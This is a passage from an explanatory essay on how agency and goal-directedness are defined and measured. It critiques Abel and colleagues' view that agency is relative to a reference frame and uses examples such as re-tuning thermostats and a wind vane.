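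Running all the tests on the same systems would help decide between the readings, but no published study seems to have compared information measures with the agent-device test or the mechanism test in this way. Albantakis comes closest by comparing information measures with causal measures, including one of agency, but she uses neither test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares its score with the mechanism test, but only on a single imagined mouse. Albantakis has published her networks and software for computing the measures, so other researchers could add the missing tests. Because each network's wiring stays the same throughout its life, whether it passed the mechanism test would depend on whether the researcher treated the meaning of the symbols as a mechanism or as an ordinary variable.

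### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that all measurements of agency depend on choices of this kind. Their definition, drawn largely from work by Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors, says that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. An observer must make a prior commitment to apply each condition, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

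They illustrate the choice of boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person feeling their way with a stick may count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the surroundings. The boundary of a learning program could likewise include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. That choice can change quantities such as the best policy.

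The second condition is meant to separate a bird flapping its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Abel and colleagues use the mechanism test as an example of how to tell them apart, and Kenton and colleagues themselves say that its results depend on which variables are chosen. The test seems to fit the fourth condition, adaptation, at least as well as the second, so it isn't obvious which property it measures, even when the properties have separate names.

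Identifying a system's goals requires an additional principle because behaviour alone never determines them. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore exclude uninteresting goals by adding a rule, such as a preference for simple goals or the principle of maximum entropy. On adaptation, Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

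Some verdicts in the table depend on modelling choices. If the observer adds "show the latest wind direction" to the list of goals, the vane's odds change from 64:1 in favour of "device" to about 3:1 in favour of "agent". The re-tuning thermostat fails the mechanism test if the causal graph treats its stored bit as an ordinary variable.

Abel and colleagues conclude more than their argument supports. They say that the agency of any system is relative to a frame, but their four supporting claims concern "nearly all" agents, "many" systems or the existence of some cases. A system has to meet all the conditions in the same frame to count as an agent, so a system that failed at least one of them in every frame would be a non-agent whichever frame the observer chose. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

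The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A passenger on a train and someone on the platform disagree about how fast a suitcase is moving, but a formula converts one speed into the other, and both agree on whether the suitcase has fallen off the rack. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such a formula. But the thermostats' behavior, like the suitcase's fall, is the same whichever variables the observer puts in the graph. After a swap, the re-tuning thermostat acts differently at the same temperature and the fixed one doesn't, and the observer can choose only whether to call that change adaptation.

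Some frames are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise that it should be clear how to measure and set every variable, and that no value of one variable should logically exclude a value of another. A variable for "the heater is on in a cold room" breaks the second rule if the graph also has a variable for temperature, because the first variable can't be true when the room is hot.

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's idea of usefulness could become a formal principle, with predictive or explanatory power as the standard. For the thermostats, the choice would depend on how often people swap heaters for coolers. If nobody ever does, an observer loses nothing by leaving the direction out, and the two thermostats get the same verdict. If each room has a cooler half the time, an observer who expects the re-tuning thermostat to always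 follow its heater rule will be wrong at half of all steps.
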